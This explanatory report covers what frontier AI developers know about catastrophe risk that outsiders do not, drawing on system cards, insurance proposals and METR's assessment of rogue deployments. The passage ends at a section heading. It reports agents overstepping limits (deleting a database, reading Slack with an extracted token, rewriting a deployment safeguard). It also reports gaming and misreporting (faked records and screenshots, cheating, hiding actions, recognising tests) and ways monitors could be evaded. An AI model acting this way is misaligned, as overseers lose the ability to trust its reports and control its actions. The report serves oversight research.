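# What frontier AI developers know about their own catastrophe risk that outsiders do not

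## What it means for a developer to know more than outsiders

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Its staff run the first tests on a new model, read the first logs of it misbehaving, and know how well the company guards the model's weights, the files of numbers that would let a thief run it. Regulators, insurers, academics and the public learn some of this later but never learn the rest. People disagree about whether knowing more helps the companies better judge the risk of catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or very large economic loss, up to human extinction.

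The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, says that developers "possess critical information about their AI systems that external stakeholders lack". This includes the training data, safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. The report adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a copy, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a stronger claim in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the adequacy of their protective measures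 and about the level of risk itself. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that government indemnify developers for a fee. The government would set the fee by surveying experts under a truth-telling scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum, because an agency working alone "would struggle to collapse the information asymmetry".

None of these sources estimates the size of the gap between what developers and outsiders know. Trout asserts in a single sentence that the gap exists. Bengio and colleagues spend most of their passage on training data and the cost of replication, and claim only that policymakers "sometimes" lack evidence that would help them decide.

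There is also testimony, though old, that developers' lead over outsiders is small. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. In the longer quotation that Simon Willison posted in July 2024, she argued that free access gives people an intuitive sense of the capabilities and the risks. More recent evidence from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures model capabilities, also suggests a short lead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so outside researchers can study a roughly comparable model fairly soon. But that lag is measured from the closed model's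 release, so the developer's full lead also includes any months it had the model internally. Outside researchers also can't learn about the developer's logs, security measures or staff by studying another company's model.

### Why the answer matters

A government might charge developers a risk-priced fee, which rises with the estimated probability and cost of a catastrophe. In an invented example, officials think a planned training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so they charge the expected loss of $100 million. If unpublished test results inside the company would justify an estimate of 1 in 1,000, the fee should be $1 billion. Because it is charged too little, the company goes ahead with a run that it might have delayed or made safer at the full price. Officials can also overcharge a careful company whose good results nobody outside has seen.

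Officials who cannot assess a risk directly tend to base their fees on something they can observe. The United States set its indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed factor, and Trout points out that operators could not lower such a fee by running the plant more carefully. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the subject, expects something similar from private insurers of AI. The industry has virtually all the relevant expertise, he writes, and insurers who cannot price one company's technology instead use the scale of its operations and the sectors it sells to. He still thinks crude premiums are worthwhile because they can discourage a company from doing too much of a risky activity, even if they cannot reward it for taking more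 care. If he is right, the information gap is less of a problem for a policy that aims to slow all developers down than for one that aims to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

Insurers have long faced this problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists information asymmetry among the eight classical criteria, associated with Berliner (1982), for whether a risk is insurable. The usual worry is adverse selection. If an insurer charges every company the same average price, those with alarming private evidence find the cover cheap and buy it, while those with reassuring evidence find it expensive and stay away. The insurer's losses then rise, and it raises the price. Some evidence suggests that insurers already misjudge their AI customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one thought their policyholders'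 AI risk management was adequate, while only one in five businesses in the other reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and the businesses were ordinary users of AI, so this is only a hint about frontier developers.

The lack of information also makes regulation harder. A regulator has to decide which systems to examine and what to require of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee developers but can only compel its disclosure through oversight. In one attempt to solve this problem, *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the US administration to require transparency about developers' internal capabilities, testing and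 incidents.

### Five kinds of private information

Private information here means facts or well-founded judgements about a system's danger that the developer has and outsiders lack. A method for cheaper training is a trade secret, but it counts only if it bears on the danger. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which several Google DeepMind staff helped write, lists in a table what developers could usefully report to governments. Most of what the companies know about catastrophe risk fits under five headings similar to the paper's.

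Unreleased capabilities are what a model can do before, or without, public release. They matter most under internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will exist there first. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, since the system is already doing real work, though only inside the company. The internal system may also differ from the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system read proprietary code or launch training runs. Someone who tests the public chatbot is testing the same underlying model with more restrictions and fewer permissions. Public release also brings user complaints, academic studies and press coverage, which internal use does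 not.

Internal evaluation results are the findings of a company's own tests for dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders read such conclusions in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The company keeps the test transcripts and decides how much of them to summarise. Because system cards are published when models are released, a model used only inside the company may never get one. Stix and colleagues recommended also writing system cards before internal deployment, for cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

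A near-miss is an event that did little harm but shows how a much worse one could happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a case from outside the frontier companies, in which a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover it. That incident became public, but if a developer's own agent had done the same on an internal server, outsiders might never have heard of it. Public incident collections would not have helped much. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues described it in 2024, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near-misses.

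Security posture is how hard it would be for a thief, a disloyal employee or the model itself to get at the weights and the company's internal systems. Kwon and Casper give the example of an employee with the right permissions who redirects an internal AI system toward harmful goals. Only the company can count the people who hold those permissions. Developers have a reasonable excuse for secrecy here, since a published list of weak points helps attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) anticipates that developers may publish less about some risks for this reason. It argues for assessors who see non-public information, because public information is often misleading and may not reveal major risks.

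Safety culture is whether staff raise concerns when caution would take extra time or money, and what happens to those who do. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that Kokotajlo, on leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Employees knew the terms of the exit agreement well before the public did. It is harder to say how much this shows about the danger of any particular model, and of the five kinds of knowledge, safety culture is the least direct evidence of the probability of catastrophe.

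### Evidence, judgement and unread records

These kinds of information also differ in whether anyone can check them. Logs, test results and access to the model itself are verifiable evidence, because outsiders who have them can examine them and reach their own view. A law can compel a company to hand over this evidence and punish it for forging any.

Some of what a developer knows is judgement that no one can verify. An experienced engineer may believe that the next model has a 5% chance of escaping its owners' control. Her belief may rest on hundreds of small observations that she could not list, and it may be the best estimate anyone has. But if she tells a regulator 1% instead, no document will show that she believed 5%. Compelled disclosure therefore does little to reveal such knowledge. An elicitation mechanism is a scheme of questions and payments that makes the honest answer the most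 profitable one, and the argument for it depends on whether it can reveal judgements like hers.

Developers also hold unexamined records, which are data that nobody in the company has read or understood. A developer that runs large numbers of agents can accumulate far more text than its staff could ever read. If that text contains a warning sign, the company holds the evidence and a court could order it to hand that over, but no employee's estimate of the risk reflects it. Paying for honest opinions would not reveal it. Someone has to read the logs, and an outsider with access might do that just as well as an employee.

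### Ignorance and disagreement

Much of what outsiders don't know about AI catastrophe, developers don't know either, and so cannot disclose. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave when they train it, and they cannot give robust numerical assurances that it will avoid a given harm. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to build comprehensive risk models from limited historical data as an unsolved question, and it names developers' own safety and risk-modelling teams first among those to work on it.

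Insurance prices illustrate the difference between what only a developer knows and what nobody knows. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that covering catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars would cost a developer roughly 6 to 10% of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. He attributes insurers' reluctance to a novel, fast-moving technology with virtually no case law or loss data. Opening the developer's files to insurers would probably lower the price somewhat, but it would not create a loss history.

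Outsiders may well know more than developers about some parts of the risk. The chance of a catastrophe depends both on what a model can do and on how well hospitals, power grids and governments would withstand an attack, and an AI company has no special knowledge of how well a hospital would. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agentic AI products and found that they identified the risks of their own product's intended use better than the wider downstream harms to society. These were not frontier developers, so the result may not carry over.

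Two people can read the same log and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 20% because they began with different views about how such systems behave, so an insider who is more worried than an outsider does not necessarily know more. Any disagreement that would remain if the outsider saw everything the insider has seen is a difference of opinion. An employee's alarm may reflect private information, a difference of opinion, or both, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take safety jobs at these companies and to quit them in protest. Two of the three scientists who endorsed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are academics, so people could share its signatories' fears without working at a frontier company.

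### Four questions for each case

The information gap is the difference between what the developer and a well-informed outsider could infer about the risk at a given time. To look for this gap in a particular case, one can ask what information the company had, who inside it knew, when outsiders learned it, and whether it would have changed a careful outsider's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe.

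Identifying who knew about a risk distinguishes a warning that was concealed from one that was never read. A security team may know something that never reaches the executives who sign the system card, and a survey of executives would miss it. It also matters when outsiders learned, because a one-week gap and a one-year gap call for different remedies, and outsiders may learn too late if the model is already in use.

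A careful outsider has read the system cards and already assumes that the companies have some bad news they haven't published, so private information should change her estimate of the risk only if it is worse or better than she assumed. By Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose she puts the chance of some disaster at 1%. A log that is five times as likely to exist if the danger is real should raise her estimate to just under 5%, while a log that is equally likely either way should leave it at 1%, however embarrassing it is to the company.

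## Unreleased models and internal test results: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, for some time before outsiders could try them. Both models proved unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The developers later published enough dates to estimate how long they knew this before anyone else did.

### The two timelines

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early training results suggested to staff that the model would be very capable. They held it back for 24 hours to review its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set), because they wanted assurance that it would not damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic had never done this before an internal launch. On 24 February 2026 it released an early version internally. In testing, the model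 could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that measures how much models can do on their own, tested it before release. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

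OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts when it first used Astra internally. Astra was already in training around July, because the company paused some of that training for two weeks after earlier OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month. OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet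 stricter security controls, and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI would not give a date for general availability. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

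| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February 2026 | No date in OpenAI's August and September posts |
| Worrying cyber results | Between February and April | First days of August |
| First outside testing | Before 7 April | Before 3 September |
| Public announcement of the danger | 7 April | 7 August |
| Release | 7 April, to selected partners | From 3 September |

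Anthropic's staff were ahead of the public on Mythos Preview by at least six weeks, or somewhat longer counting from the early signs in training. OpenAI published its conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it, but the 7 August post contains no test scores, so outsiders could not check the conclusion for about four weeks.

In late September OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mother Jones reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had taken. Outsiders know about this fault but cannot examine the model for others. If OpenAI never releases the model, it may not publish a system card, and the test results may never leave the company. OpenAI has also published mathematics papers produced by a model that it has not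 released. Mathematicians can check the proofs and learn something about the model's ability, but the proofs reveal little about how it behaves when it has access to a company's servers.

### How large the lead is

Three months is a reasonable round figure for a developer's lead, since it is longer than the dated part of either timeline. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best models have recently gained about 14 to 15 points a year on it, or about 3.6 points in three months. METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, a three-month lead multiplies it by 2 to the power of 3/4, or about 1.7. A company whose public model can handle a ten-hour task would then have an internal model that can handle a task of about 17 hours. For the six weeks of Mythos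 Preview alone, the gains are about 1.7 points on Epoch's index and a factor of 1.3 in task length.

These numbers are modest, and anyone who follows the trends can assume, without inside knowledge, that the companies have something a few points better than what they sell. How far a new model departs from the trend is private, and Mythos Preview seems to have departed from it quite a lot. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, mostly from benchmarks that are not public, and compared the slope of its progress before and after various break points. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the break point. Multiplying 3.6 points by those ratios gives roughly 7 to 16 points. This estimate is crude because Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, and because the error bars for Mythos Preview are wide, since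 few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it.

An average over many benchmarks also hides the capabilities that matter most for catastrophe. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to build working exploits, in a test setting that lacked some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic first tried this with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

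Astra's results are even more uneven. OpenAI built 22 challenges from software resembling components of its internal systems, such as the proxies that control what leaves a network. Astra solved 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. On a biology test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. An outsider who knew that Astra was a few points ahead of Sol on a general index would have overestimated its improvement at this kind of biology and greatly underestimated its improvement at escaping from a software container.

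The conversions also omit the wider permissions a model may have inside the company and how it tends to behave. No one could have learned from index points or hours of task length that GPT-6.1 Astra was prone to misreporting its work.

### What the system cards contain and omit

Both companies published a great deal. Anthropic's card runs to well over 200 pages and includes unflattering findings. On rare occasions, the company's models took actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and in still rarer cases they seemed to hide having done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, which Anthropic's staff worked with but the later partners never did. A tester who examined only the released model would therefore have seen better behaviour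 than Anthropic had seen in February and March, and would have had to learn about the rest from Anthropic.

OpenAI supplied unusually concrete numbers on misbehaviour. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, replayed the last step with Astra and with Sol in a simulated workspace, and had an automated monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going into production. None of this caused harm, since the workspace was simulated. Outsiders could not have produced this kind of evidence about ordinary internal use, because only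 OpenAI has its employees' task histories.

The omissions have different justifications. OpenAI withholds the configurations, the methods and the names of the products that Astra broke into, because some of those products may still be unpatched. That seems right, and readers lose little by it. To estimate the risk, they need to know that Astra compromised a widely used browser, but not which one.

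Anthropic's main omission, which is harder for a reader to work around, is the detail behind its conclusion that AI assistance did not cause the sharp acceleration in progress seen with Mythos Preview. The cause matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The concern is a feedback loop in which each model helps build a stronger one faster than anyone can check. Anthropic's most direct evidence was that the gains came from particular advances by human researchers, which it confirmed by interviewing the people involved. But those advances are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic admits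 that this is the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave external reviewers more detail.

Anthropic also argued that computing power limits research. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but the company estimated that the overall pace of progress had risen by less than a factor of two. Doubling that pace through productivity alone would take an uplift about ten times larger. The company added that several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to be overstated when someone checked them.

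The opinion of one executive, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, weighed most in the end. After talking to employees and watching them work, the officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic calls this an informed decision whose basis is hard to explain to others, which makes it a clear example of unverifiable judgement. Not everyone inside the company agreed. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already stand in for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold that discussion this time.

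### What the developers do not know either

Much of the information in these test results is uncertain, including OpenAI's risk labels. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology, the level below Critical, as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may now be too easy to tell models apart. One of the passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers. Astra scored 63% on a set of questions about laboratory know-how, below the threshold of 80%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, on the grounds that a model trained to refuse a question may still know the answer. This is a sensible way to find an upper bound, but it means that nobody knows whether Astra could give a novice dangerous help in a laboratory, and OpenAI notes that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.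 OpenAI has also described planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The label "High" may therefore reflect either a finding or a precaution, and outsiders should treat a precaution as weaker evidence of what a model can do.

The evidence for the Critical designation is firmer, though still open to argument. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and they intervened only to supervise it for safety. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the commercial version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw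 no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Whether these results meet the threshold of "many hardened real-world critical systems" depends on how one interprets that phrase, and OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation by applying the Critical designation.

Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons are similar. It judged that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, which could cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The supporting evidence is fairly good, since no trial participant using the model produced a plan without critical flaws. But the model nearly matched leading experts on a test of designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic took as a sign that it could "significantly uplift" teams doing such work. The company also concedes that, on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and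 many other models already give significant help to the relevant attackers simply by making them more productive. It says it will probably rewrite the policy. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model crossed the lower threshold, for known weapons, and applied safeguards regardless.

Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words rather than numbers. It describes catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it holds its finding on automated research with less confidence than for any earlier model. About halfway through the year, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary of alignment risk in the system card for the successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. A regulator setting a risk-priced fee could not tell from the wording how much that correction should change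 the fee. Someone at Anthropic may have a numerical estimate, but it is also possible that no one does.

The tests are becoming less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI found that some of the flaws had been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI responded by building a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored above the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks no longer help to show that a model falls short. Anthropic also reports that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models can do.

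Astra's written reasoning also suggests that it recognised many of its tests, which weakens them as evidence. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute raised a similar doubt about its own simulations. In OpenAI's replay of employee tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding every case in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring,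 but a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

OpenAI has far more transcripts than Apollo could read in three days, and it would learn things from them that Apollo could not. But if the model suspected it was being tested, no number of transcripts can establish how it acts when it believes the stakes are real. Both OpenAI and outsiders are guessing about that, and they would still be guessing if a law opened every file. By contrast, people inside Anthropic know what research advance was behind Mythos Preview and how its early versions behaved, and an outsider could learn both in an afternoon if the company agreed to share the information.

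### Proposals for disclosure about internal models

Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would keep more of their best systems to themselves for commercial reasons. They argued that a company that uses its own AI to do AI research can pull ahead of its competitors, and the further ahead it gets, the less it gains by selling access. Mythos Preview partly fits the prediction, although Anthropic said it held the model back because its hacking ability was dangerous. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about how companies used AI internally, so their recommendations were broad.

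Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turned the idea into a list of questions. They begin by changing the definition. Stix and colleagues counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it, so Astra would have dropped out of view on 3 September. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, whether or not the public can use it too. Their questions cover what these models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards surround them and who governs their use. Companies that balk at the full list should answer four questions first:

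- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do on finding them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The Astra card partly does this. In three paragraphs on internal deployment, OpenAI describes encrypting the model's files, monitoring all its tool use, alerting staff who can stop a task, and restricting access at first. Those paragraphs do not include the share of training changes that a person reviews, which is arguably the best single indicator of how much the company relies on the model's good behaviour.

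Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or whenever use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. If Anthropic had filed a quarterly report on 23 February, the day before Mythos Preview went into internal use, the next would have been due on 24 May, nearly seven weeks after the public announcement. Only the requirement to report significant changes would have led to a report on the model before the announcement, and that requirement depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that it is significant. The paper leaves the definition of "significant" to future work.

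There are reasonable objections to publishing all this. A company that reveals how much computing power it devotes to internal research may push its competitors to do the same. Publishing details of a monitoring system helps attackers, and potentially a misaligned model, evade it. Companies may also investigate less thoroughly if they must publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues propose to address most of these objections by having companies publish summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or auditors. This approach would have suited both the unpatched software in the Astra tests and Anthropic's research advance.

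They admit that such reports would be difficult to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used as evidence against them. That seems plausible for a claim such as the number of staff with access, but less so for one like the Responsible Scaling Officer's, which no later record could show to have been dishonest. They also suggest giving outsiders direct access to internal models, as four companies have since done for METR. But a report can contain only what someone has already found out, whoever writes it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so even a complete and honest report filed in July would not have mentioned it.

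## What four companies showed an outside evaluator: METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and supervised those models. METR published its conclusions on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report is probably the most direct measurement so far of the gap between what developers and outsiders know, because the same researchers saw both the public and the private evidence.

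METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that built them. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A few such agents might do no harm, but agents that nobody could find or shut down would be a serious loss of control. METR assessed companies rather than single models, so it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

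### How METR ran the exercise

Each company first gave METR access to its best internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem. The company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR could test claims about capabilities itself, but it had to rely more on what the companies told it about their internal practices. A mistaken or evasive answer about those practices could have carried over into the public version of the report.

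METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Companies could remove details or have METR present them anonymously. They have more reason to remove embarrassing findings than reassuring ones, so this step probably made the public version milder. METR admits that it lost some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, which made those claims look weaker than they were. Anonymity also means that a regulator can learn that one of the four companies has a weakness but not which one, and so cannot charge that company a higher fee. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

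METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This helps careful outsiders, who would otherwise have to guess how bad the missing material was. But METR made what it calls a subjective judgement about what was important, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. A redacted detail that didn't affect METR's conclusions might still have mattered to a reader who started from different assumptions.

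The companies had no right to approve the joint public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A company could have used that week to argue for softer wording, but it had much less influence over the report than it would have had under METR's earlier agreements, some of which required METR to submit evaluations for approval.

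The companies' right to withdraw without public notice could have caused the largest bias. Any company could leave, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information, and a company with alarming results had the most to gain from leaving. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, the published report could look the same as it does now. The right to withdraw could also have influenced METR even if no company used it, since pressing a company too hard might have driven it out. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies do give it access to their models and free usage.

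Most of these pressures tend to make the public version milder, so readers can trust the alarming findings METR published more than they can trust that there were no others.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR grouped its findings under three headings: means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

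METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, as it is when rewriting an existing program or making code run faster, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent would need to keep a rogue deployment hidden from people looking for it.

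To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It scored each one for deceptiveness and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user had asked for. Secure AI Now, an advocacy group that wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory, puts the total at 44 incidents in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent created a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished a task. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look implausibly precise. According to Secure AI Now, 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating.

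The 44 incidents support METR's conclusion that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. They do not give a rate of misbehaviour, because the total depends on how hard each company looked and how much it chose to report. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its finding on motive rests mostly on what agents did while trying to complete tasks.

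The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads this reasoning has a good chance of noticing a plan. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model could defeat the monitoring there with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that defeating the monitoring would be very hard for current models, which have to write down their plans.

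Human supervision was looser than an outsider might have assumed. Secure AI Now reports that agents often had permissions comparable to employees', and that METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of the agents' actions. Automated checks did not always make up for this. In a separate review in March, discussed below, METR advised Anthropic to expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

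METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By August it was investigating OpenAI's agents for their part in the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

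### Which findings needed private access

METR used public system cards and tests of released models as well as what the companies gave it. An outsider with enough skill and money could have reached some of its conclusions without special access.

| Finding | What an outsider could have learned | What access added |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do days or weeks of engineering | Most of it, by testing released models | Results from unreleased models and accounts of internal use |
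| Agents cheat and deceive on hard tasks | Most of it, from system cards and tests | Incidents the companies had not published |
| Models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks | Some of it, by testing models with reasoning switched off | Details of model design and statements about training |
| Monitors catch much misbehaviour but have weaknesses | Very little | Information about the monitors and the exercise inside Anthropic |
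| A large rogue deployment would fail | Some of it, from agents' poor strategic judgement | Evidence about each company's safeguards |

Access mattered most for the reassuring part of METR's verdict. Outsiders could guess from the system cards that agents sometimes misbehave, but it was much harder for them to rule out that agents could do so on a large scale without anyone noticing. The companies told METR, for example, that their best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR says its access and the breadth of its analysis let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. The private information therefore seems to have reduced uncertainty about the risk more than it raised the estimate.

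The comparison between internal and public models depends heavily on the date. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview during METR's assessment window, and the company announced the model about three weeks after the window closed. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was rough because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Outsiders had neither this result nor the system card on 16 March but had both by 19 May, although most of them still could not use the model.

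An outsider would therefore have seen a wide gap in capabilities when the assessment window ended in March and a much narrower one nine weeks later, when METR published in May. The gap later widened again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October Anthropic had finished training three more models that it had not released, the first of them in July. Anthropic's announcement of the model did not, however, make the information about monitors and permissions public, so outsiders depended on METR and the companies to publish it.

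### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

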